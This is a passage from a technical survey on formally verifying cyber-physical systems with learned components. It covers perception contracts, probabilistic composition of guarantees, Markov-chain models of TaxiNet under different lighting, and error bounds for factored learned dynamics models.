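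Combining the separate results could also be harder than the proposal suggests. The controller takes the whole image as input, so a proof about it needs the set of possible whole images. If the result for each generator is only a box of possible pixel values, the combined set includes images in which the parts show different states, such as a spacecraft on the left with its exhaust on the right. This is the same loss of information as with a and b in the small network.

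Like Akinwande and colleagues' guarantee, all of these proofs hold for the real system only as far as the generated images match the camera's. It would be enough for the controller to respond to every real image with a command that it could also give for some generated image of the same state, even if the pixels differ. But proving this runs into the original problem that nobody has a formula for the real images. Engineers can test this condition on samples, as they do for a perception contract. Peper and colleagues describe formally bounding the gap between real and generated images as an open problem.

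### Linking the network's proof to the system's

Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements of the system. Engineers usually prove the property and its connection to the requirements with different tools. They use a neural network verifier for the property and often an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof that a person helps to write, for the connection. Someone then has to make sure that the property is the same in both tools.

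Proving that a neural network meets its contract is hard because the system's proof uses physical units, while the network usually takes rescaled numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. The paper presents a language, also called Vehicle, for writing a network's contract once, in physical units. The language's compiler translates the contract into a penalty for training, queries for a verifier, and a statement for a theorem prover.

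Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 metre per step from one step to the next. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network takes the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and outputs a change u in the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

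|u + 2s − s′| < 1.25.

This is enough to keep the car on the road forever. In the model, the car's next sideways movement equals its last one, plus u, plus the change in the wind. If p is the current position and p′ the previous one, the next position is therefore

2p − p′ + u + (change in wind).

Replacing the positions with the sensor readings adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The next position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the contract applies again at the next step. By induction, a car that starts from a safe state stays on the road at every step.

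The network takes readings rescaled from [−4, 4] metres to [0, 1]. Vehicle converts the limit of 3.25 metres to 0.90625 and adjusts the rest of the contract to match, so the engineer doesn't have to write the rescaled version.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle from one theorem prover to four and verifies a simulated medical device in which a network chooses drug doses. The network must keep the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the new dose below a safe limit. Doses must be far enough apart that the drug from earlier doses is already declining when a new dose arrives. From this contract, a proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the concentration stays within the limit forever, whereas tools that compute reachable states rarely cover more than a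 few hundred steps.

The dosing network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and takes five inputs, including drug concentration and body weight. A contract for a network that reads camera images would still need to describe those images.

The theorem prover also doesn't check the verifier's work. For example, a proof in the prover Rocq uses a stored result from the verifier as long as the relevant files haven't changed, according to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*. A bug in the verifier or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the final theorem false without the prover detecting it. Daggitt and colleagues expect to fix this with verifiers that output a proof for the theorem prover to check.

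## Combining guarantees that hold with some probability

Most perception contracts are based on tests, so they hold only with some probability. The contract algebra doesn't handle probabilities, so engineers need another rule to calculate the probability that a combined contract holds.

### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose one contract holds on a random run with probability at least p₁, and another with probability at least p₂. They fail with probability at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, so both hold with probability at least

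1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is the union bound again, applied to components instead of time steps. It is true however the failures are correlated.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives a slightly higher figure, p₁p₂, but requires the failures to be independent. Failures of vision components often aren't, because the same darkness or rain affects all of them. Suppose a car has two vision components that each work on 90% of drives. The union bound is 80% and the product is 81%, but the true figure depends on why the components fail:

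| Cause of the failures | Both work | At least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 81% | 99% |
| Both fail in the dark, on the same 10% of drives | 90% | 90% |
| One fails in the dark (10% of drives), the other in glare (another 10%) | 80% | 100% |

If the car needs both components, such as a lane detector and a traffic-light classifier, multiplying their success probabilities underestimates how often both work when they share a weakness, and overestimates it when they tend to fail in different conditions. A shared weakness is much more dangerous when one component is a backup for the other. If two pedestrian detectors each fail on 10% of drives, both would fail on 1% of drives if their failures were independent, but on 10% if both fail because of darkness on the same drives.

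For two contracts that rarely fail, the union bound is lower than the product p₁p₂ by only (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If each contract holds with probability 99%, the union bound is 98% and the product is 98.01%. With many contracts, the union bound becomes useless. For fifty contracts at 98% each, it is zero, while the product is 36%.

### Mixing tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses the union bound to combine different kinds of evidence about components. An engineer can assume a contract, test it in a simulator, or prove it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

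Each piece of evidence has a probability p and a confidence c. The probability p is a lower bound on how often the system's runs meet the contract. If the engineers repeated the whole series of tests many times, at least a fraction c of the resulting bounds would be correct. For example, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure give a p of 99.3% with a c of 99.9%. A proof gives 100% for both, and for an assumption the engineer supplies both numbers.

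If two contracts have bounds p₁ and p₂ with confidences c₁ and c₂, the tool's composition rule gives the combined contract the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 with confidence c₁c₂. The bound holds however the contracts' failures are correlated, but multiplying the confidences is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Vin and colleagues state this as an assumption, but it can fail in practice because, as they point out, one simulation can provide evidence for several contracts. Engineers who reuse simulations this way could apply the union bound to the confidences as well, which would barely lower the combined confidence. For two confidences of 99.9%, both methods give about 99.8%.

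A second rule, called weak merge, combines two contracts for the same component under different conditions. If the first contract's assumption holds on a fraction w of runs, the first contract holds on at least p₁ of those runs, and the second holds on at least p₂ of the others, the merged contract holds with probability at least

w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂.

With w = 35%, p₁ = 100% and p₂ = 90%, this is 93.5%. The merged contract ensures only that one of the two guarantees holds, which is enough when both guarantee the same thing. The tool applies this rule by drawing random starting scenes. It counts scenes covered by a proved contract as successes and simulates only the rest.

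One of the two case studies is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within some error of the true distance, so is the median, because it could only be above or below that range if two readings were too. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. Both conditions hold in 35% of scenes, so those scenes need no tests.

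The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. Its assumed guarantees cover the conditions in 53% of scenes.

| | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that need no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, compositional | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, testing the whole system | 91.55% | 99.61% |
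| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone's figures are consistent with every simulated flight having succeeded. About 1,770 successful flights give a bound of 99.61%, and twice as many give 99.81%. Skipping 53% of the scenes lets the same simulation time cover about twice as many scenes, which explains the whole improvement.

The braking result is harder to explain. The compositional analysis reached a better bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in 8 hours, but skipping 35% of the scenes lets the same simulation time cover only about 1.5 times as many. Whole-system testing may have recorded failures in scenes that the compositional analysis counted as successes, in which case part of the improvement comes from trusting the assumed guarantees. The analysis also assumes that full braking slows the car as specified with probability 99%, so the union bound can never guarantee more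 than 99% for the whole system.

Neither case study contains a real perception network. The simulated sensors add random errors to the true distance or position, and the "learned" camera in the braking system reports the true distance plus a little noise. Vin and colleagues assumed rather than tested the sensors' guarantees and the vehicles' responses to commands. The bounds hold for the simulator, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

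Writing proofs may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. The Lean proofs for the braking system took a person a long time, while Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote those for a similarly complex drone system in a few minutes. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it.

### A separate model for each lighting condition

Watson and colleagues start from the measured errors of a real network, TaxiNet. They sort its test images into bright and dark, and for each group they build a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright images. In another 44, it got the position right but estimated that the aircraft was turned to one particular side. In dark images, it got both right in 499 and made the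 same mistake in 621.

Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability of each estimate. Together with the controller and the dynamics, these probabilities define one Markov chain for bright light and another for darkness. The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five distance intervals and three heading intervals, plus an error state that the aircraft can't leave.

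Each phase of a run, which they call a scenario, here lasts 20 steps. Its effect fits into a summary (A, b). The entry of b for a starting state is the probability of an error during the scenario. The entries of A for that state are the probabilities of ending in each safe state without an error. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two safe states:

| Starting state | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Error |
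|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The two middle columns are A and the last column is b. Suppose the system starts in either state with probability 0.5. The probability of an error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The system finishes the scenario without an error in state 1 with probability 0.4 and in state 2 with probability 0.45. If the scenario then repeats, the second run adds 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.125, for a total error probability of 0.275. In general, a scenario with summary (A₁, b₁) followed by one with summary (A₂, b₂) has the summary (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). This calculation is exact for the model. It avoids the looseness of a union bound because A records where the error-free runs end.

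For TaxiNet, an error means exceeding the 8-metre or 35-degree limit. The next table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios in a row. In each column, the aircraft starts in the stated region with probability at least 90% and may otherwise start anywhere.

| Lighting | On the centreline, pointing straight | Within 4.8 m of the centreline | More than 4.8 m to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
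| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images, as earlier work did. Its figure of 0.307 for an aircraft that starts well is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Lighting affects errors at every step of a run, but in the pooled model the light is redrawn independently at each step. Darkness followed by bright light is worse than the reverse for all three starting regions, probably because the dark phase leaves some aircraft in positions from which they can't recover even with good perception.

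Computing the summaries took 79.56 seconds, and combining them for any sequence then took almost no time. The model checker PRISM took 7.027 seconds to compute the error probabilities for two bright scenarios, but 481.692 seconds for 64. Summaries therefore save time when engineers analyse long sequences or many different ones.

### Bounding the error over an unknown sequence

Nobody knows in advance how often the light will change during a day of taxiing. Watson and colleagues therefore give rules, which they call acceleration rules, that bound the error for any number of scenarios. To use them, an engineer needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the safe states and an error bound ε such that:

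- if φ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error during it is at most ε;
- φ holds again at the end, for the runs that had no error.

The probability of an error over k scenarios is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If every type of scenario meets both requirements with the same φ and ε, the bound holds for any mixture of them in any order. The formula can multiply probabilities without requiring the scenarios to be independent because ε bounds the chance of an error among the runs that have survived so far, whatever happened to them earlier.

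In the two-state example, let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst case is a probability of 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The surviving runs are then in state 1 with probability 0.58 and in state 2 with probability 0.42. If the starting probabilities are swapped, these become 0.37 and 0.63. So φ holds again in every case, and ε can be 0.17. The paper uses an ε of 0.15, which is too low for the worst case. Over ten scenarios the bound is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84.5%, while the true worst case is 80.2%. The bound is higher because it uses the worst allowed starting probabilities for every scenario.

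To find a suitable φ, Watson and colleagues pick a value of ε and define φ as the condition that each type of scenario would cause an error with probability at most ε. An automatic solver then checks whether φ persists. If it doesn't, they try a larger ε.

For TaxiNet in bright light, this worked with an ε of 1%, so the bound for ten scenarios is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε was 30.6%, so the bound is 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. This φ is stricter than the starting conditions in the table, from which two dark scenarios can cause an error with probability 55.1%.

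They also modelled a small racing car that steers with a laser scanner, treating each track segment as a scenario. On straight segments ε was zero, so the model car never crashes on a straight track of any length. Allowing right turns raised ε to 13%, and allowing left turns as well raised it to 74%. A designer could conclude that left turns need work, but Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities too seriously because the models are so coarse.

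### Errors that last for several steps

Within a scenario, the Markov chain draws each estimate at random, based only on the lighting and the current state, so two wrong estimates in a row are no more likely than the individual error rates imply. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but real errors probably come in clusters, as they did in the AutoLand runs. If a shadow or a patch of wet tarmac causes one wrong estimate, it will probably cause several.

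Suppose the network is wrong in 10% of images and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that any three consecutive estimates are all wrong is 0.1%. If an error always lasts for at least three steps, this probability could be close to 10%. The confusion matrix can be the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

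Lasting errors can also make a system safer than the model predicts. If a single wrong estimate is fatal, independent errors at a rate of 10% per step would make 88% of 20-step runs fail. At the same error rate, only 10% would fail if each run had either no errors or an error at every step.

Separating bright images from dark ones removes one lasting cause of errors, and engineers could do the same for rain or worn markings. But they would have to identify each condition in advance and have labelled images of it. The division into states also hides causes of error. The model puts an aircraft 1.7 metres from the centreline in the same state as one 4.7 metres from it, even if the network is much less accurate for one of them.

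Geng and colleagues' bound on the largest error in a whole run doesn't have this problem. ScenicProver's tests also check whole simulated runs, so they include any dependence that the simulator reproduces. In the drone study, the simulator set the quality of satellite reception once per flight but drew new measurement errors at every step, so the tests covered one lasting cause and assumed there were no others.

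### When the model leaves choices open

Often some of the probabilities in a Markov chain are unknown, such as those for the order in which two messages arrive or for what another driver will do. An MDP leaves these choices open, and a scheduler is any rule for making them, which may be random and may depend on the whole history. A guarantee such as "the system fails with probability at most 2%" must hold for every scheduler.

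Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking*, extend the basic assume-guarantee rule to such models. They use probabilistic automata, which are close to MDPs but let components synchronize on shared actions. For a safety property G and an assumption A that is also a safety property, the rule has two premises:

- Under every scheduler, M1 satisfies A with probability at least p.
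- Every scheduler for M2 under which A has probability at least p also gives G a probability of at least q.

It follows that M1 and M2 together satisfy G with probability at least q, under every scheduler.

Their example is a sensor that detects a fault and tells a device to shut down. The sensor should send a warning first, but skips it with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and does so with probability 0.9 without one. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown signal", with p = 0.8, and let G be "the device never fails to shut down correctly". The rule proves G with q = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. If the device's contract covered only the case with a warning, a union bound would give only 0.8, because it would count every missing warning as a failure.

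Schedulers make the second premise hard to check. When the device is analysed alone, a scheduler determines whether the warning or the shutdown signal comes first. If the verifier checked only schedulers that make a fixed choice, the only one to satisfy A would be the one that always sends the warning. The verifier would then wrongly report that the device never fails. It must therefore include schedulers that choose at random, such as one that sends the warning with probability 0.8.

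Such schedulers arise because the scheduler of the whole system has access to both components. Its choices for one component can depend on events in the other, so they look random when the first component is considered alone. They can also depend on the past, even if the whole-system scheduler uses only the current joint state, because a component's history carries information about the other component's state. To check the premise, Kwiatkowska and colleagues search for a single scheduler that satisfies A with probability at least p and violates the bound on G. They solve this multi-objective problem by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the model. If no such scheduler exists, the premise is true.

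A scheduler can also run M1 forever and never let M2 act again. This is harmless for safety properties, because a component that stops can't cause anything bad. But it can prevent a property such as "the message eventually arrives" from holding. For such properties, Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider only fair schedulers, under which every component keeps acting.

With that restriction, the rule also covers averages. In another example, a machine does two jobs, each either fast or slow. Each attempt at a fast job takes one second but fails with probability 0.1 and has to be repeated, so a fast job takes 10/9 seconds on average. A slow job always takes three seconds. If the controller requests at most 0.5 slow jobs on average, the expected total time is at most 2 × 10/9 + 0.5 × (3 − 10/9) = 19/6 seconds. Besides this limit on slow jobs, the proof uses only the fact that the controller never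 switches the machine off.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues added the method to PRISM. On several large case studies, it was much faster than verifying the whole system, and it handled some models that were too large to verify whole. The method takes the assumptions as given. An earlier version covered only safety properties, but extensions of it had already used learning algorithms to generate the assumptions.

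### Probabilities known only within a range

All of these methods treat the probabilities in the model as exact, but a confusion matrix gives only estimates. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the rules of Kwiatkowska and colleagues to models whose probabilities are uncertain. The paper is theoretical and builds on their conference paper, *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025).

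In a parametric model, the probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. One parameter can appear in several components; for example, fog density might raise the error rates of both a camera and a laser. If one premise holds for every parameter value in a region R₁ and the other for every value in R₂, the conclusion holds for every value that lies in both R₁ and R₂. It may also hold for values outside this overlap. In one of the paper's examples with two parameters, the composed proof covers every case in which the first parameter is at most 0.1, but the property is true at least up to 1/9.

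Under another rule, if raising a parameter can only lower each component's probability of satisfying the property, whatever the scheduler, the same is true of the whole system. If the parameter is fog density, for example, engineers would need to check only the highest density.

In a robust model, each probability lies in a set. For example, an error rate may lie between 5% and 10%. An imagined opponent called nature picks a value from the set at each step. Mertens and colleagues show that the assume-guarantee rules still work if the sets are convex, nature may use the whole history, and the method of combining components keeps the sets convex. The rules fail if nature must choose one value per state and keep it. In the combined system, nature can choose different values for joint states that contain the same state of M2. The value for that M2 state can then change during the run, which a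 proof that assumed a fixed value doesn't cover.

The version that fails is the more natural one for a perception network, since a trained network's error rate in a given state and condition is usually fixed but unknown. Engineers can still use the version in which nature may change its choice at every step, because nature could also make the same choice each time. Its guarantees therefore hold for a fixed error rate too, but the proven probability may be lower than the true one.

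## Factored models of learned dynamics

The probabilities in a learned dynamics model are uncertain too, and a full table of them can be too large to learn or store. Splitting the model by state variable, as with the warehouse robot's predictors for battery charge and position, makes it much smaller and lets engineers test each predictor separately. Good results on these tests imply a good model of the whole robot only under conditions that the tests don't check.

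### One small table per variable

In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables s₁, …, sₙ. The next value of each variable depends on the action a and on a few current variables, called its parents. The probability of a whole next state is a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | parents of s′₁, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | parents of s′ₙ, a).

If a factored model has ten variables with ten values each, and every variable has two parents, then each variable's table covers 100 combinations of parent values and ten next values, for a total of 1,000 entries per action. The ten tables together have 10,000 entries per action, compared with 10²⁰ for a full table over the joint states.

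Smaller tables also need less data. A million recorded transitions for one action would cover at most 0.01% of the 10¹⁰ joint states, but they would give each variable an average of 10,000 examples per combination of parent values. Osband and Van Roy (2014) prove in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* that the reward an agent loses while learning grows at most polynomially with the size of the small tables, if the agent knows each variable's parents from the start.

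Boutilier and colleagues proposed factored MDPs in 1995, and Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, surveyed planning methods that exploit this kind of structure. A standard example comes from Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*. An administrator looks after a ring of computers, earns money for each one that works, and can reboot one computer per step. A rebooted computer always works at the next step. Any other computer depends on its own state and on that of the previous one in the ring:

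| Computer now | Previous computer now | Probability of working next |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.95 |
| Working | Failed | 0.475 |
| Failed | Working | 0.0475 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.0238 |

With 100 computers there are about 10³⁰ joint states, but 400 numbers describe what happens without a reboot.

### How local errors add up

Suppose an engineer has learned each factor from data and has a bound on its error. This error is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let eᵢ be an upper bound on the distance between the learned factor i and the true factor, for all values of its parents.

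If two distributions are at distance e, it is possible to draw one value from each in such a way that the two values differ with probability only e. Draw the real next state and the model's next state like this, one variable at a time. The two states differ in some variable with probability at most

ε = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ,

so the joint step is within ε in total variation. *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (2009) and, later, Osband and Van Roy state this bound for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. If each eᵢ comes from data and is wrong with some probability, those probabilities add up as well.

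For longer runs, assume the real system and the model start in the same state and choose actions by the same rule. While their states agree, each step makes them diverge with probability at most ε, so they diverge within T steps with probability at most Tε. Their probabilities of reaching an unsafe state within T steps therefore differ by at most Tε.

Planners often use a discounted value instead, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the two runs have separated by step t with probability at most tε, and a separated pair differs by at most R at each step. Summing γᵗtεR over all t gives a value error of at most

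γRε / (1 − γ)².

*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) derives the same factor, γ / (1 − γ)², for the error in how often a system visits each state, with later visits weighted less.

These sums grow quickly. Ten factors that are each within 0.001 give an ε of 0.01, and over 50 steps the bound is 0.5. If the probability of a collision is 1% under the model, the true probability could be as high as 51%. Multiplying the per-step chances of staying together, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, lowers the bound only to 0.395.

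The large errors that the bound allows can occur. Suppose ten machines each break down independently with probability 0.001 per step, and a learned model assigns breakdowns probability zero because its training data contained none. Each factor is within 0.001 of the true probability, but the model predicts a 0% chance of at least one breakdown over 50 steps when the true chance is 39.4%.

The 50-step bound falls to 0.01 only if each factor is accurate to within 0.00002. For a variable with two values, guaranteeing that accuracy with 99.9% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 9.5 billion samples for each combination of parent values. An accuracy of 0.001 takes about 3.8 million.

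The bound also requires each eᵢ to hold for every combination of parent values, but a neural predictor's test error is an average over recorded data. Recordings of an expert driver may contain hardly any examples of combinations such as high speed on a wet bend. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes the question as whether a world model has learned reusable dynamics or only the behaviour in its training data. It treats this as a matter of generalizing across factors such as an object's position and a robot arm's pose.

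### Variables that change together

The derivation assumed that the true probability of the next state is also a product. This assumption can fail even when every factor is exactly right.

Suppose two computers share a power supply that the model leaves out, and the supply is on or off with equal probability at each step. Each computer works with probability 0.5, and the two always agree. A learned model with a separate factor for each computer can get both probabilities exactly right, but it draws the two states independently:

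| Outcome | True probability | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the first works | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the second works | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both fail | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two agree with probability 1, but the model gives this event a probability of 0.5, so its total variation error is at least 0.5, and here it is exactly 0.5. The additive bound would give an error of zero, since e₁ and e₂ are both zero. With ten computers on the same supply, the actual error would be 0.998. No test of a single factor can detect this error, however much data it uses. This is the same problem as correlated failures among perception components, except that it occurs in the dynamics model.

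Adding the distance between the true joint distribution and the product of its own factors makes the bound correct again. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proves a bound of this form for learned models of several agents, adding a term for the correlation between agents to the sum of their separate errors. In the power supply example, the correlation term is 0.5. Estimating this term requires joint data on the variables, which brings back some of the work that factoring was meant to avoid.

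An engineer who knows about the dependence can put it into the model. Guestrin and colleagues allow a variable to have a parent within the same time step, so the supply could become a variable that both computers depend on. The engineer could instead merge the dependent variables into one factor. If two ten-valued variables each have two ten-valued parents and share none, merging them replaces two tables of 1,000 entries with one of a million.

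### Compact models with complicated consequences

Even a perfect factored model doesn't make it easy to work out what happens over many steps. In the ring of computers, each computer's state depends on the starting states of two computers after one step, three after two steps, four after three, and eventually all of them.

Correlations appear just as fast. If all the computers in a ring of four start out working and nobody reboots any of them, their states are still independent after one step. After two steps, each works with probability 0.882, so two neighbours would both be down with probability 1.4% if their states were independent. The true figure is 3.3%, because a failure at the first step tends both to persist and to spread. The factors in this calculation are exact, so the whole error comes from treating the computers as independent after the first step.

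*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) gives a small network whose variables all start out independent and are fully correlated by the third time step, or by the second if an observation arrives.

The same thing happens to sets of reachable states. If two computers both copy the state of a third, the reachable states are "both working" and "both failed". Listing each computer's possible values separately would also allow the two states in which only one computer works, much as a box of neuron values allows combinations that a network never produces.

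A planner's value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, also tends to depend on all the variables. Guestrin and colleagues point out that even trivial factored MDPs can have a value function that lacks the model's structure. They considered an explicit value function infeasible for more than about ten computers. Osband and Van Roy note that finding the best policy for a compact factored MDP can take exponentially long in the worst case.

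Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value function by a weighted sum of small functions, each of a few variables. A linear program can find the weights, but it has constraints for every joint state. They replace these exponentially many constraints with an equivalent set whose size is polynomial when the variables interact sparsely. This let them solve problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

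The method also provides a check on its own result. Let β be the largest amount, over all states, by which the approximate value differs from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If their policy iteration algorithm converges, its policy loses at most

2γβ / (1 − γ)

compared with the best one. For a γ of 0.95 and a β of 0.1, that is 3.8. The computer can calculate β without listing the states, so engineers get a guarantee for the particular solution they found, even though nobody can promise in advance that β will be small. The guarantee is about the model. If the model is learned, its own error has to be added.

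### When mixing keeps errors bounded

Boyen and Koller asked whether it is safe to ignore correlations at every step of monitoring, which means tracking the probability of each state from a stream of observations. Their method advances these probabilities one step with the correct model, updates them with the new observation, and then replaces the result with a product over groups of variables. Each replacement introduces some error, and the errors might build up over thousands of steps.

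Randomness in the system counteracts this. Each current state gives a probability distribution over next states. The overlap between two current states is the sum, over next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The mixing rate μ is the smallest overlap between any pair of current states. In effect, with probability μ the next state does not depend on the current one.

Boyen and Koller measure error by relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. They prove that one step of the system shrinks the relative entropy between the true and approximate distributions by at least a factor of 1 − μ. Observations don't increase it on average. If each replacement adds at most ε, the expected error is never more than

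ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … = ε/μ,

however long the run.

The mixing rate of the joint state can be tiny in a system with many variables. If N two-valued variables each flip with probability δ, each has a mixing rate of 2δ, but their joint mixing rate is at most (4δ)^(N/2). For ten variables with a flip probability of 0.1, each variable's rate is 0.2 and the joint rate is at most about 0.01.

Boyen and Koller get a better rate because the approximate distribution is a product. If every group has a mixing rate of at least μ, depends on at most r groups and influences at most q groups, the joint rate is at least (μ/r)^q. In the ring of computers, μ is the smallest overlap, which is between "working, previous working" and "failed, previous failed" and equals 0.0238 + 0.05 = 0.0738. Each computer depends on two computers and influences two, counting itself, so r and q are both 2. The joint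 rate is then at least (0.0738/2)², or about 0.0014, and the error stays below roughly 730 times the error of one replacement for a ring of any size.

The method was tested on a model of motorway traffic with ten variables to track. Dividing these into two weakly connected groups of five made monitoring 15 times faster. The theoretical mixing rate was about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the error bound was 25 million times the error of a single replacement, but the measured error averaged only 0.0006. The theory was more useful for comparing ways of grouping the variables. Smaller groups that roughly followed the network's structure had an average error of 0.015, compared with 0.13 for groups that ignored it.

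The same argument works for a learned model. If each step adds a total variation error of at most ε and the real system has a mixing rate of μ, the predicted distribution over states is wrong by at most ε/μ. With an ε of 0.01 and a μ of 0.1, this bound is 0.1 after any number of steps, whereas the bound Tε, where T is the number of steps, reaches 0.5 at 50 steps.

This doesn't help much with safety. A safety proof usually concerns the probability that a vehicle ever crashes, and a crashed vehicle stays crashed. The overlap between "crashed" and "not crashed" can then be zero, so the mixing rate is zero and the error can keep growing with T. Vehicles also move fairly predictably, so two positions a few metres apart may have no next position in common. Errors may still die out because the controller corrects them, but proving that requires a bound on gain, which is how much each component amplifies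 a disturbance, rather than a mixing rate.

### Verifying a factored model

Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, use factoring to compute the probability that a system with continuous variables stays in a safe region for N steps. A dynamic Bayesian network is the diagram of parents and tables that defines a factored transition. Their method has three parts:

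1. Divide the range of each variable into bins, and add one extra value that means "outside the safe range".
2. For each variable, compute a table of the probability of each bin, given the bins of its parents.
3. Work backwards from step N to find the probability of staying safe from each starting state.

Treating a whole bin as a single point introduces an error, which they bound by

N × (O₁δ₁ + … + Oₙδₙ),

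where δᵢ is the width of the bins for variable i, and Oᵢ measures how strongly that variable affects the next values of all the variables. A second term covers any mismatch between the bins and the edge of the safe region. Since each variable has its own part of the sum, engineers can use narrow bins for influential variables and wide ones for the rest.

Soudjani and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that divides the joint state space into cells and ignores the structure. The example is a chain in which each variable depends on itself and the one before it, with ten steps and an allowed error of 0.2:

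| Variables | Table entries, factored | Operations, factored | Operations, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 8 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹²⁹ |

The factored tables grow slowly with the number of variables, but the number of operations still grows rapidly. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about an hour for four variables and 10¹⁵ years for eight. This growth comes from the backward calculation, where the probability of staying safe depends on all the variables at once, even though each table involves only a few. Soudjani and colleagues estimate that factoring at least doubles the number of variables a given computer can handle.

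The method requires the random disturbances to different variables to be independent, an assumption that fails for the shared power supply. Soudjani and colleagues explain how to relax it by grouping variables whose disturbances depend on one another, but the method becomes less efficient as the groups get larger. The method also starts from known equations, so using a learned model would add the error of up to Tε from the previous bounds to the error from the bins.

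### Summarizing the rest of the system

An engineer often cares about one part of a large system and needs to know only how the rest affects it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) formalizes influence-based abstraction, a way of removing the other variables without loss.

*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) illustrates influence-based abstraction with a rover that drives towards a target on another planet. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan, which makes its next move more likely to succeed. The satellite's decision may depend on its battery and many other things, but the rover needs only the probability that a plan will arrive, which it can work out from the record of when earlier plans arrived. The local model therefore contains the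 rover's position, whether it has a plan, and that record. The influence is the probability of each satellite action given the record. If the influence is exact, the best policy in the local model is also the best in the full model.

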